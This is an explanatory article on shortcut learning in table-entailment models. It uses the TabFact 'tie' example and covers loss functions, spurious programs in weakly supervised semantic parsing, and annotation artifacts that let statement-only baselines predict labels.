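# Shortcut learning from correct-or-incorrect labels in entailment models

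## Table entailment and the "tie" example

A textual entailment model judges whether a statement follows from the evidence given for it, such as a paragraph or a table. Developers usually train such a model on many thousands of examples, each labeled correct or incorrect, with no reason given. A model can do well on examples like these without the reasoning that the task calls for. Some words appear more often in false statements than in true ones, so a model that has picked up on those words can guess the verdict while ignoring the evidence. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It is a problem when people use a model to check a summary or an answer against data, because the model can accept a false claim that is worded like a true one.

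### Entailment, with text and with tables

Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set out the task for a competition in 2005. PASCAL, a European research network, recorded the competition in its *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). Competitors had to mark each pair of short texts True or False, and half the pairs belonged to each class. Under the organisers' definition, the first text entails the second if people would typically infer the meaning of the second from the first. The later standard wording, repeated in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, is that a human reader would infer that the second text is "most likely true".

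The words "most likely" allow a pair to count as entailment even when the statement doesn't strictly follow from the evidence. In one of the 2005 pairs, the evidence is a text about a May 1993 shootout that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the statement is that the cardinal died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair True, although the cardinal could have died of the wounds a year later. Entailment also runs in only one direction. "Guerrillas killed a peasant" entails "Guerrillas killed a civilian", but not the reverse. Researchers usually call the evidence the "premise" and the statement the "hypothesis".

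In table entailment, the evidence is a table. Most of the work uses *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 118,275 statements that crowd workers wrote about 16,573 Wikipedia tables. Each example pairs a table and a statement with a label, which is 1 if the table entails the statement and 0 if the table refutes it. Text datasets often have a third label for statements that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Chen and colleagues dropped it because annotators agreed poorly on it and easily confused it with "refuted". Some later table datasets brought it back. In *SemEval-2021 Task 9* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), for example, competitors had to choose between supported, refuted and unknown.

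A published example shows what the two-label task involves. Eisenschlos, Krichene and Müller (2020), in *Understanding tables with intermediate pre-training*, printed the top of a lightly edited TabFact table, which ranks golfers on the 1995 PGA Tour by prize money:

| Rank | Player | Country | Earnings | Events | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greg Norman | Australia | 1,654,959 | 16 | 3 |
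| 2 | Billy Mayfair | United States | 1,543,192 | 28 | 2 |
| 3 | Lee Janzen | United States | 1,378,966 | 28 | 3 |
| 4 | Corey Pavin | United States | 1,340,079 | 22 | 2 |
| 5 | Steve Elkington | Australia | 1,254,352 | 21 | 2 |

Four statements go with it. The last column here spells out the check that each one needs; the dataset itself supplies only the label.

| Statement | Label | What settles it |
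|---|---|---|
| Greg Norman and Steve Elkington are from the same country. | Entailed | Australia in both rows |
| Greg Norman and Lee Janzen both have 3 wins. | Entailed | 3 in both rows |
| Greg Norman is from the US and Steve Elkington is from Australia. | Refuted | The first half is false |
| Greg Norman and Billy Mayfair tie in rank. | Refuted | 1 against 2 |

The third statement is half true, but its false part is enough to refute it. Checking the fourth means finding the two players' rows, reading the rank in each, and testing whether the numbers are equal. The same steps, applied to the wins column, confirm the second statement.

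In 2019, the best systems Chen and colleagues built reached about 65% accuracy on this dataset, while people reached 92.1% on a sample of about 2,000 statements. *CRAFT* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 94.7% when asked directly, and that the best system built around it scored 96.7%. But accuracy only measures how often verdicts are right, and a model can reach a right verdict by comparing two cells or by some other method.

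### From a table to one probability

The "tie" example comes from work on TAPAS, a model built to answer questions about tables (Herzig, Nowak and colleagues, *TAPAS*, 2020). It extends BERT, a widely used neural network for encoding text. Eisenschlos and colleagues adapted TAPAS to entailment.

The model first turns its input into a single string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The string contains a start marker, the statement, a separator, and the table, flattened row by row, in that order. For the golf example, the table part begins "Rank Player Country Earnings Events Wins 1 Greg Norman Australia 1,654,959 16 3 2 Billy Mayfair", with no markers between cells or rows. After flattening, Mayfair's rank and number of wins are both the token "2", and nothing in the string links either one to its column.

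Embeddings put the lost structure back. An embedding is a vector of numbers, adjusted in training, that the network looks up for a given item. Each token gets six of them: one for the token itself, one for its position in the string, one for its segment (statement or table), one for its column, one for its row, and one for its numeric rank. The last needs care, because it has nothing to do with the golf table's own "Rank" column. Wherever the values in a column are numbers or dates, TAPAS sorts them and numbers them upwards from 1 for the smallest; 0 means that no comparison applies. Herzig and colleagues added this because word pieces can be a poor representation of numbers. Counting only the five rows above, a few tokens would get these values:

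| Token | Segment | Column | Row | Numeric rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tie" in the statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "1", Norman's rank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "2", Mayfair's rank | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "Australia", Norman's country | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "1,654,959", Norman's earnings | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The input encodes the difference between the two players' ranks twice, in the tokens and in the numeric-rank embeddings, so a model that fails to compare the ranks does not fail for lack of information.

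The network adds up the six vectors for each token and passes the sums through a transformer, a stack of layers in which every token's vector takes in information from the vectors of all the others. Out comes one vector per token. For the verdict, the model keeps only the vector of the first token, the start marker, which by then can hold information from the whole statement and table. Call it h. In the base-sized BERT it has 768 numbers. A small network with one hidden layer reduces it to a single number z, and a sigmoid function squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

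z = w · tanh(Wh + b) + c

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here W, w, b and c are weights learned in training, and p is the model's probability that the table entails the statement. A statement counts as entailed if p is above 0.5, the cut-off Chen and colleagues used for their own BERT-based model.

This output has no room for the comparison itself. Large language models often do better when they write out their steps before answering. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested both ways of answering on TabFact's harder test statements. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 64.1% right when it gave only a verdict and 84.5% when it reasoned in writing first. They did not train the model on TabFact's labels, so the gap reflects how the model answers and does not show what verdict-only training would do to it.

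### What the loss measures

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is, and it adjusts the weights to bring that number down. The usual choice for a sigmoid output is binary cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues used it to fine-tune their BERT-based model, which means that they took a network already trained on general text and trained it further on TabFact's labels. With y for the label (1 for entailed, 0 for refuted) and natural logarithms, the loss on one example is

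loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

For "Greg Norman and Billy Mayfair tie in rank", y is 0 and the formula reduces to −log(1 − p). If the model gives entailment a probability p of 0.9, the loss is 2.30. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 0.11.

Suppose two models both output 0.1, one because it looked up the ranks and found 1 and 2, the other because it gives a low probability to any statement containing "tie". Their losses are identical because the formula depends only on p and y. The correction that training sends back through each network also starts from the same value, because the derivative of the loss with respect to z is p − y, here 0.1. If the model that compares ranks outputs 0.2 instead, its loss is 0.22, about twice that of the model that reacts to the word.

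### The 2021 post

Julian Eisenschlos, then an AI resident at Google Research in Zürich, explained the work to a general audience in January 2021. The problem, as Eisenschlos (2021), in *Learning to Reason Over Tables from Less Data*, described it, is that a training example contains no information about the verdict beyond one binary value. That makes it hard to train a model that generalises, especially when the training signal is scarce. A model that meets statements one at a time, each with nothing but its verdict, may latch on to "spurious patterns" and predict from those. The pattern that Eisenschlos chose as an example was the presence of the word "tie" in the sentence about Norman and Mayfair, which a model might use "instead of truly comparing their ranks". Only the comparison would keep working beyond the original training data. (Readers who go to the post should know that it swaps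 the usual names and calls the statement the premise.)

The "tie" example is an illustration, though later retellings can easily make it sound like a finding. Neither the post nor the 2020 paper includes a count of how often "tie" occurs in TabFact's entailed and refuted statements, or a test of whether any model relies on it. Eisenschlos did not specify which verdict the word is supposed to predict, though "refuted" is a natural guess because the example sentence in the paper has that label. The word occurs nowhere else in the paper. Eisenschlos and colleagues grouped validation statements by trigger words, such as "than", "more" and "same" for comparisons, but "tie" is on none of their lists.

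The mechanism is still plausible, and the loss allows it. Testing the claim requires both a count over the dataset, to see whether "tie" appears more often with one label, and an experiment on a trained model, to see whether the model depends on the word.

### Cue and shortcut

A cue is a surface feature of the input, such as the word "tie", that is statistically associated with a label in the data, whether or not any model uses it. A shortcut is a decision rule that a trained model follows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. The paper uses "shortcut features" and "shortcut opportunities" where work on language tends to use "cue", though it also mentions "superficial cue words". Its example is BERT on a dataset of arguments, where the presence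 of "not" was enough to pick the right line of argument more often than chance.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by the data on which a rule works. Suppose a model has memorised the sentence about Norman and Mayfair together with its label. It gets that training example right but does no better on new sentences. This is ordinary overfitting, and a test on fresh examples exposes it. A rule that labels every "tie" statement as refuted is harder to detect. If 90 of every 100 such statements are refuted in the training data (an invented figure), roughly the same will be true of a test set drawn at random from the same source, so the rule will score about 90% on those statements. It fails on "Greg Norman and Lee Janzen tie in wins", which the golf table entails. Comparing the values in the table, which Geirhos and colleagues would call the intended solution, works for both entailed and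 refuted statements.

They demonstrate this with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects changed corners. It had learned to use position instead of shape, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended feature.

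Unlike a corner of a picture, the word "tie" is part of the sentence's meaning. A model that reasons properly also needs the word, because it indicates that the model should test for equality. The rule is a shortcut because it bases the verdict on the word alone, without using the table. Geirhos and colleagues describe something similar in image recognition, where networks classify a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a real property of animals, but the networks use it as if it were the whole definition.

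### Two kinds of scarcity

In that passage, Eisenschlos called the training signal scarce because each label contains so little information. A label with two equally likely values carries one bit, so the labels for all 92,283 statements in TabFact's training set total less than 12 kilobytes, while a base-sized model has 110 million weights to set. The labels don't record which cells mattered or what to do with them. Even a large dataset can have this kind of scarcity, which is the kind relevant to the "tie" example.

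The other kind of scarcity is a shortage of labelled examples, which is what "Less Data" in the post's title refers to. Eisenschlos and colleagues studied it by training on fractions of TabFact, down to 5% (around 4,500 statements) and below. Collecting more labels would address this shortage but may not help with the other problem. If another ten thousand "tie" statements were added and nine in ten were refuted, the word would still predict the label just as well as before.

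In addition to their labels, Chen and colleagues released a small, richer dataset of about 1,400 statements paired with human-written programs. Each program is a sequence of table operations that leads to the verdict. For the sentence about Norman and Mayfair, such a program would fetch the two ranks and test whether they are equal.

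## What a correct-or-incorrect label leaves undetermined

Most TabFact statements come with a label but no program. The label for the sentence about Norman and Mayfair is "refuted", and comparing the two players on any column gives that label, because they differ in rank (1 and 2), country (Australia and the United States), earnings, events (16 and 28) and wins (3 and 2). A model that compares their wins or their countries therefore gets the right label, as does one that outputs "refuted" for every statement containing "tie".

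### Labels that separate the rules

A label can separate two rules only where they give different answers. For example, "Greg Norman and Lee Janzen tie in wins" is labeled "entailed" because both have 3 wins, but they differ in every other column. Any rule that always compares ranks, countries, earnings or events therefore gets it wrong, as does the rule that predicts "not entailed" from the word "tie".

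A rule that always compares wins passes that test, but it wrongly accepts "Billy Mayfair and Corey Pavin tie in rank". Both players have 2 wins, but their ranks are 2 and 4, so the sentence is false. A looser rule, which accepts a tie if the players match in any column, also fails on this sentence.

| Rule | Norman and Mayfair tie in rank (refuted) | Norman and Janzen tie in wins (entailed) | Mayfair and Pavin tie in rank (refuted) |
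|---|---|---|---|
| Always compare ranks | right | wrong | right |
| Always compare countries | right | wrong | wrong |
| Always compare earnings | right | wrong | right |
| Always compare events | right | wrong | right |
| Always compare wins | right | right | wrong |
| Accept if any column matches | right | right | wrong |
| Refute if the statement says "tie" | right | wrong | right |
| Compare the column that the statement names | right | right | right |

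Of the rules listed, only the intended one gets all three labels right, partly because the list is short. A rule that accepts "tie in wins" and refutes "tie in rank" without looking at the table would also get them right. Ruling it out requires a fourth label, such as one for the false statement "Greg Norman and Billy Mayfair tie in wins".

Some rules can't be told apart using this table. All five ranks are different, and so are all five earnings, so comparing ranks, comparing earnings and reacting to the word "tie" all give "refuted" for every pair of players. A true tie in wins counts against all three rules. Distinguishing between them requires a different table, such as one in which two golfers share third place.

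### How much one label rules out

Even at one bit each, labels quickly eliminate rules unrelated to the right answer. If true and false statements are equally common, such a rule will match one label half the time and n independent labels with probability 2^-n. Out of a million unrelated rules, about 977 would match all of the first ten labels, and about one would match all of the first twenty. By this arithmetic, TabFact's 92,283 training labels should be more than enough to eliminate unrelated rules.

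A cue is different because it correlates with the right answer. Suppose 80% of "tie" statements are false. (The golf table comes close, since 41 of the 50 possible statements that two of the five players tie in one of the five columns are false.) The rule "refute if the statement says tie" then stays about 80% accurate on such statements, no matter how many labels it is tested against.

Training lowers the average loss, so a model can keep a rule that is sometimes wrong. A model that gives entailment a probability of 0.2 for every "tie" statement has an average loss of 0.50 nats, against 0.69 for a model that always outputs 0.5. A learner that dropped every rule at its first mistake would probably drop this one soon, since the chance of the rule matching twenty labels in a row is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. Each new label also gives a model that already has the cue only about 0.72 bits of information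 on average, rather than a full bit, because the cue makes the label mostly predictable.

An answer that is a number or a name rules out many more wrong programs than a true-or-false label does. If the question is "How much did Billy Mayfair earn?", the answer, 1,543,192, appears in only one of the golf table's 30 cells. A program that read a cell at random would find it one time in 30, so the answer carries about 4.9 bits. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2021) built *HiTab*, a dataset that pairs questions with tables that have nested headings. They searched 15,000 random programs for each question, with some rules to prune the search, and found an average of 6.12 that returned the right answer, or about one in 2,450. If the answers were true or false, a random program would be right about half the time.

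Coincidences still happen. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, give the example of a medal table and the question of how many nations won more than ten silver medals. The answer is 5. A program that looks up Japan's rank also returns 5. When Cheng and colleagues checked programs by hand on 150 questions, the rate at which wrong programs produced right answers was between 19.0% and 39.3%, depending on the training method. (It fell to between 10.3% and 23.9% when they also used annotations of the relevant cells and calculations.)

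### Spurious programs

The program that looks up Japan's rank is a spurious program: it returns the right answer but does not express what the question means. With true-or-false labels such programs are everywhere. In the notation used for TabFact, the intended program for the sentence about Norman and Mayfair would look roughly like this:

eq( hop( filter_eq(Player; Greg Norman); Rank ); hop( filter_eq(Player; Billy Mayfair); Rank ) )

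Here filter_eq finds a player's row, hop reads one cell from it, and eq tests whether the two cells are equal. The program returns False, which matches the label. It still returns False if "Wins" replaces "Rank" in both places.

The 2^-n arithmetic gives little protection against unrelated programs here. A rule that covers the whole dataset must match thousands of labels, but a program like this one applies to a single sentence, which usually comes with one table and one label. So n is usually 1, and about half of the unrelated programs match the label.

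Chen and colleagues ran into this problem with one of their two original systems for TabFact, the Latent Program Algorithm. ("Latent" means that the data does not include the programs, so the system has to find them.) It works in four steps:

1. It matches phrases in the statement to table cells with the same text, such as "Greg Norman".
2. It uses trigger words to narrow down a set of about 50 functions. The word "more", for example, makes the "greater than" function available. "Tie" is not a trigger word, though the list has no entry for plain equality either, so that test presumably needs no trigger.
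3. It tries the remaining functions on the matched values, then on the results of those functions, and so on. It keeps the programs that use up all the matched values and end in True or False. The search stops once it has more than 50 programs or a program grows beyond seven steps.
4. A small neural network, the ranker, scores how well each program fits the statement. The system runs the program with the highest score and gives its output as the verdict.

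The ranker needs training examples of good and bad programs, and the labels are the only information available for telling them apart. Chen and colleagues therefore counted every program that returned the right label as a positive example and every other program as a negative one. For the sentence about Norman and Mayfair, the programs that compare rank, country, earnings, events and wins would all count as positive.

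A ranker can still learn something from such examples because, across many statements, programs that express a statement's meaning always match its label, while other programs match only some of the time. Test accuracy was 58.2% when all the programs found for a statement voted with equal weight and 65.0% when the ranker picked one, which is consistent with this explanation.

Chen and colleagues then checked by hand how often the search had found the right program. In a sample of 100 statements, the system had matched phrases to cells correctly in 58%, and the right program was among the candidates for 51% of those. The search had therefore found the right program for just under 30% of the sample, and the ranker would have picked it less often than that. They concluded that the system often reached the correct label for the wrong reason.

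Even if the system had picked the right program whenever it was available, that would account for only 30 of the 65 points of accuracy. The other 35 or so, more than half of the correct verdicts, must have come from wrong programs. The right program was missing for 70% of statements, so the system would have been right on about half of those, the same as chance. The coverage estimate comes from a sample of only 100, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower, but it would have to be more than twice as high for right programs alone to explain the accuracy.

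Unlike the rule about the word "tie", these wrong programs read the table, but they read the wrong cells or perform the wrong operations. They are also easier to catch, because a person can check the program the system writes, whereas a classifier like TAPAS outputs only a probability.

Later systems had the same problem. In *LogicalFactChecker*, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2020) used a very similar search to find programs for training a program generator. They used the generated programs to guide a larger network instead of running them to get the verdict, and reached 71.7% accuracy. When they reviewed 400 randomly chosen cases, misleading programs were still the most common cause of error.

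### Rewarding the verdict alone

A system can also learn to write programs by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a reward, and adjusts its weights so that rewarded outputs become more likely. Chen and colleagues adapted an existing program generator, the Neural Symbolic Machine, and rewarded it according to whether its program returned the right label. (Developers now train language models with right-or-wrong rewards too.)

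The generator reached 54.1% accuracy on the test set, where always guessing the more common label gives about 50%. It reached 55.4% on the simpler statements, most of which concern a single row. Chen and colleagues attributed the low accuracy to an "underspecified" reward. Accuracy rose to 63.5% when they trained the generator on programs from the Latent Program Algorithm's search before using reinforcement learning.

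Spurious programs may not be the whole explanation for the 54.1%. Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, distinguish two difficulties in learning programs from answers. One is that wrong programs earn rewards. The other is that there are so many possible programs that the model may never try the right one, and so never get rewarded for it. Starting from programs that a search has already found helps with the second difficulty, even if many of those programs are spurious. The experiment doesn't show how much each difficulty contributed.

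### Narrowing down the candidates

One remedy changes how training gives credit to the programs that match the label. With the ranker's original loss, every one of them counts:

loss = −Σ log p(z), summed over all programs z that return the right label

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Program Enhanced Fact Verification with Verbalization and Graph Attention Network*, objected that at most one of these programs is correct, so the sum can give too much credit to spurious ones. It also doesn't match how the system works in use, when it runs only the top program. They replaced it with a margin loss:

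loss = max( p(best wrong-label program) − p(best right-label program) + γ, 0 )

"Best" means the highest score, and γ is the margin by which the second program should beat the first. Suppose that γ is 0.2, the comparison of ranks scores 0.7, and the comparison of wins and the best program returning True each score 0.6 (invented figures). The loss is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.1. Training then raises the score of the comparison of ranks and lowers the score of the program returning True. It does not directly raise the score of the comparison of wins. But if the comparison of wins had scored 0.75, training would have raised its score instead of that of the comparison of ranks, because the loss does not distinguish the correct comparison from the incorrect one.

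With the same underlying network, test accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.5%. Accuracy counts correct verdicts, so it doesn't show how many of the chosen programs were correct. *Exploring Decomposition for Table-based Fact Verification* (Yang and Zhu, 2021) used the same loss to choose programs for splitting complex statements into simpler ones.

Checking a program against more than one label works much better. Goldman and colleagues worked with a dataset of statements about pictures of coloured shapes, such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall". Each statement came with four pictures and a true-or-false label for each. They rewarded a program only if it was right about all four, which cuts the chance of a random success from 1/2 to 1/16. (This assumes that the four results are independent, and for some programs they won't be.)

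They also trained a version with a separate reward for each picture. The table compares the two versions on the development set. Consistency is the share of statements for which the program gave the correct label for all four pictures.

| Reward | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| For all four pictures together | 85.7% | 67.4% |
| For each picture separately | 58.2% | 11.2% |

Always answering "true" would have scored 55.3%, so the version with separate rewards had learned very little. But the joint reward was not enough on its own. The full system was first trained on examples that Goldman and colleagues generated from 106 hand-annotated sentence patterns, and it kept a record of programs that had worked for similar sentences. With neither of these, accuracy was 53.2% and consistency 7.1%.

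Pairing the same statement with different evidence also works against cues. If a statement appears with four pieces of evidence, a rule that uses only the statement's words must give the same answer all four times, so it gets at least one wrong whenever the four labels are not all the same. This also applies to a classifier like TAPAS, whereas a margin loss over programs needs a list of candidate programs. It does require extra labels. Goldman and colleagues mention that Panupong Pasupat and Percy Liang had earlier done something similar, showing crowd workers shuffled versions of Wikipedia tables to eliminate spurious programs.

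Lee and colleagues found a way to use more evidence without more labels. They took all the programs a search had found for a statement and ran them on pictures that belonged to other, similarly worded statements, usually 80 of them. Nobody had labelled the original statement for these pictures, so they took the majority result for each picture and discarded any program that agreed with the majority on fewer than 80% of the pictures. The method assumes that correct programs mostly agree with one another, while spurious ones go wrong in different ways.

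On the same picture dataset, this raised consistency on the test data from 74.0% to 75.2%. Every program had already passed the four-picture check, so this gain was in addition to the check's. Lee and colleagues labelled the programs for 30 training statements by hand and found that 99.5% of the programs the filter discarded were spurious, but that it caught only 40% of the spurious ones. Requiring full agreement with the majority caught 82%, but the model trained that way did worse. They suspected that such a strict filter discards too many good programs early in training, when the model still needs to explore.

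The majority can also be wrong. For the statement "There are 2 black blocks", the filter gave the maximum score to a program that tests for at least two black objects and to one that only tests whether any box contains an object. It discarded the program that tests for exactly two black objects, which Lee and colleagues considered the correct one. Goldman and colleagues, working with the same dataset, had listed the opposite mistake among their system's errors. Their system read "there are 2" as "exactly 2" instead of "at least 2".

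## How words come to predict labels

A model can keep the rule "refute if the statement says tie" through thousands of training labels only if "tie" occurs more often in false statements than in true ones. In most entailment datasets, such imbalances come from the people who wrote the statements. Researchers call the patterns these writers leave in the data "annotation artifacts."

### Writers' habits

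For SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences about it: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. People who do this repeatedly fall back on a few strategies. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) identifies some of them. Workers wrote true sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or by dropping an exact number. They wrote sentences that might be true by adding a detail or a purpose. They wrote false ones by negating something or by saying that the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts almost any other activity. The word "cat" also came to predict the false label, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

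The SNLI guidelines may have encouraged writers to use certain words for certain labels. The example in the guidelines used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence. Both "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

To measure how well such habits predict the labels, researchers train a model on the statements and labels without the evidence. If the dataset tests what it should, this statement-only baseline can do little better than always guessing the most common label. Three groups independently tried this in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that looks at which words and word pairs occur. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used InferSent, a neural sentence encoder, on ten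 datasets. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, used Naive Bayes, which multiplies one probability per word and ignores word order.

| Dataset | Source of the statements | Model | Accuracy without the evidence | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | fastText | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | Crowd workers | InferSent | 69.0% | 34.3% |
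| SNLI | Crowd workers | Naive Bayes | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers | fastText | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| SICK | Hand-made rules | Naive Bayes | 56.7% | 56.7% |

MultiNLI was built the same way as SNLI but draws on many genres of text. SICK is the most interesting comparison with SNLI because its sentences also come from photo captions and use much the same vocabulary. But its makers used rules to derive the sentences, and Tsuchiya suspected that this was why the classifier found no pattern there. That may be right, but SICK also has only 4,500 training pairs, more than half of which share one label, so the classifier had much less to learn from.

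Artifacts can also arise without a human writer. In Poliak and colleagues' survey, the InferSent baseline did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, including some that software had generated from older data. On one of these, it scored 86.6% without access to the evidence, while the best published system with access scored 80.6%. In another, software had replaced a word with a supposed paraphrase, and the bad replacements produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations", which look suspect even without the evidence.

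A model that does have the evidence could in principle ignore all this. Tsuchiya trained a network on complete SNLI pairs and then replaced every word of the evidence with a symbol for "unknown word". It still got 54.1% right. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set by whether fastText had guessed the label from the statement alone. The best of the three full models they tried scored 93.4% on the statements that fastText got right and 72.7% on the others. (The others may be harder for honest reasons too, so not all of that gap has to come from artifacts.)

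### Altered claims

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset with evidence from Wikipedia, and its writers made false claims by altering existing ones. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing one label, and came within about 8 points of a leading system that used the evidence. BERT could do this because certain phrases in the claims predicted the label. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in claims labeled "refutes", as were 88% of the occurrences of "failed to".

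Some of BERT's accuracy may instead come from facts it learned in its general training, which included Wikipedia. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained another model, InferSent, twice, once with word vectors learned from a large body of text and once with random vectors, which contain no knowledge of the world. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned vectors and 54.1% with the random ones, so prior knowledge helped a little, but most of the advantage over guessing came from patterns in the claims.

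### Finding the words

The usual measure of how strongly a word goes with a label is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a word and a label is log(p(label | word) / p(label)). The fraction compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated, so PMI is zero when the word doesn't change the label's probability. If half of all statements are labeled "refuted" and 80% of those containing "tie" are, the PMI of "tie" and "refuted" is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47 with natural logarithms.

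PMI can rank rare words too high. A word that occurs only once, in a false statement, has a PMI of log 2, or 0.69, which puts it above "tie". Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to every count. That word's counts become 101 and 100, and its PMI falls to 0.005. For a word with 738 uses in false statements and 185 in true ones, the counts become 838 and 285, and the PMI is still 0.40. Schuster and colleagues instead multiplied the logarithm by p(word, label), which moves frequent phrases such as "did not" to the top of the list.

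None of the five words most associated with contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. A classifier reaches 67% by adding up many small hints, so there may be no short list of words to remove. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, gives an extreme example from outside entailment, a popular collection of real and fake news articles. After Verma removed duplicates and obvious giveaways, a simple word-counting classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 1) of 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights only lowered the score to 0.926. The real articles all came from one newswire and followed its house style throughout.

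### Language models as writers

Developers increasingly ask language models to write entailment data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers and had each model write statements for a third of SNLI's training captions. BERT trained on the statements alone scored between 86% and 96% on the three machine-written datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one.

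The models also repeated patterns that predict the label, and they used fewer of them than people did. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by saying that the people in it were swimming. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set of about 134,000 statements that GPT-4 wrote, and 92% of the uses of "swimming" are in contradictions. A Naive Bayes classifier given only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each machine-written dataset, but on SNLI it barely did better than always guessing the most common label. Some of the models' patterns also appear in human writing, since BERT trained on SNLI's human-written statements did better on GPT-4's statements (88%) than on SNLI's own. These models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered, so the figures are a poor guide to what a careful developer would get today. Generated statements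 can also be cleaner than human ones, as *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) found for scientific claims.

### How TabFact's writers worked

Chen and colleagues knew about these results when they built TabFact and designed the writing process to avoid artifacts. Workers first wrote true statements about a table. In other assignments, workers then had to write false versions of those statements by changing words, phrases or sentence structure while keeping the style and length. They could not simply insert "not" or "never". True and false statements both averaged 13.8 words.

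Chen and colleagues then ran the statement-only test. BERT without the table got 50.5% of the test statements right, which is about what guessing gives, and they took this as evidence that the rewriting had worked. Compared with FEVER or SNLI it plainly had. The makers of *FEVEROUS* (2021), a fact-checking dataset that uses table cells as well as sentences, had similar success by another route. They monitored the association between words and verdicts while the annotation was still going on, and their claim-only model scored 58% where the commonest label gives 56%. (INFOTABS, a dataset about Wikipedia's infoboxes, does much worse on this test.)

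The 50.5% is a little less reassuring because the same BERT scored 50.4% in one set-up where it did have the table, with the cells strung together. It reached 65.1% when templates turned the cells into sentences. A score near 50% can therefore mean that the network failed to learn. That is less likely when ordinary sentences are the only input, but one result from one classifier can't rule it out.

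### Why 50.5% does not clear "tie"

Suppose "tie" occurs in 1% of TabFact's statements and 80% of those are false (both figures are invented). A model that uses the word, and guesses on everything else, has an accuracy of

0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 80% = 50.3%

The cue "tie" adds 0.3 points to the model's accuracy. About 128 of the 12,779 test statements contain the word, and the model gets 102 of them right instead of 64. The standard error on a test set of this size is about 0.44 points, so the gain is too small to distinguish from sampling error. A model that scores 50.5% could be using several such words.

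The baseline measures how well the wording predicts the labels across the whole dataset. This makes it useful for checking whether the benchmark as a whole is flawed, but it can easily miss a problem with a single word. Someone using the model to check a league table, where level scores are common, would still encounter the problem constantly.

TabFact's writing process could have produced such a word, because workers edited statements in only one direction, from true to false. The following explanation is conjecture. A worker could quickly make the true statement "Greg Norman ranks above Billy Mayfair" false by writing that the two players tie. This edit works for nearly any two players and any column, because most values in a table differ. Writing a true statement with "tie" takes more effort, since the worker first has to notice two equal values.

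When an editor turns a true statement into a false one, a word left unchanged appears once under each label, so it stays balanced. An added word appears only in the false statement, and a deleted word only in the true one. In one example from Chen and colleagues, "John E. Moss and Phillip Burton are both re-elected" became false when a worker replaced Burton with George Paul Miller, which leaves "both" balanced. In another, the true statement says John J. McFall was unopposed, and the false version says he "failed to be re-elected though being unopposed". The editor added "failed to", one of the phrases that predict false claims in FEVER, and the ban on "not" and "never" did not prevent this.

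As an invented example, suppose workers write 100 true statements containing "tie". When others rewrite these to make them false, half of the new versions keep the word, usually because the edit changes a name instead, which gives 50 false statements with "tie". If editors also add "tie" to 350 other false statements, the word appears in 400 false statements and 100 true ones, and it predicts "refuted" 80% of the time. If editors never add it, it appears in 50 false statements and 100 true ones, and it predicts "entailed". Editing could therefore make the word predict either label. Later filtering might shift the balance again, since reviewers removed about 27% of the false statements and only 18% of the true ones. Counting the true and false statements that contain "tie" in the finished dataset would show which label it predicts.

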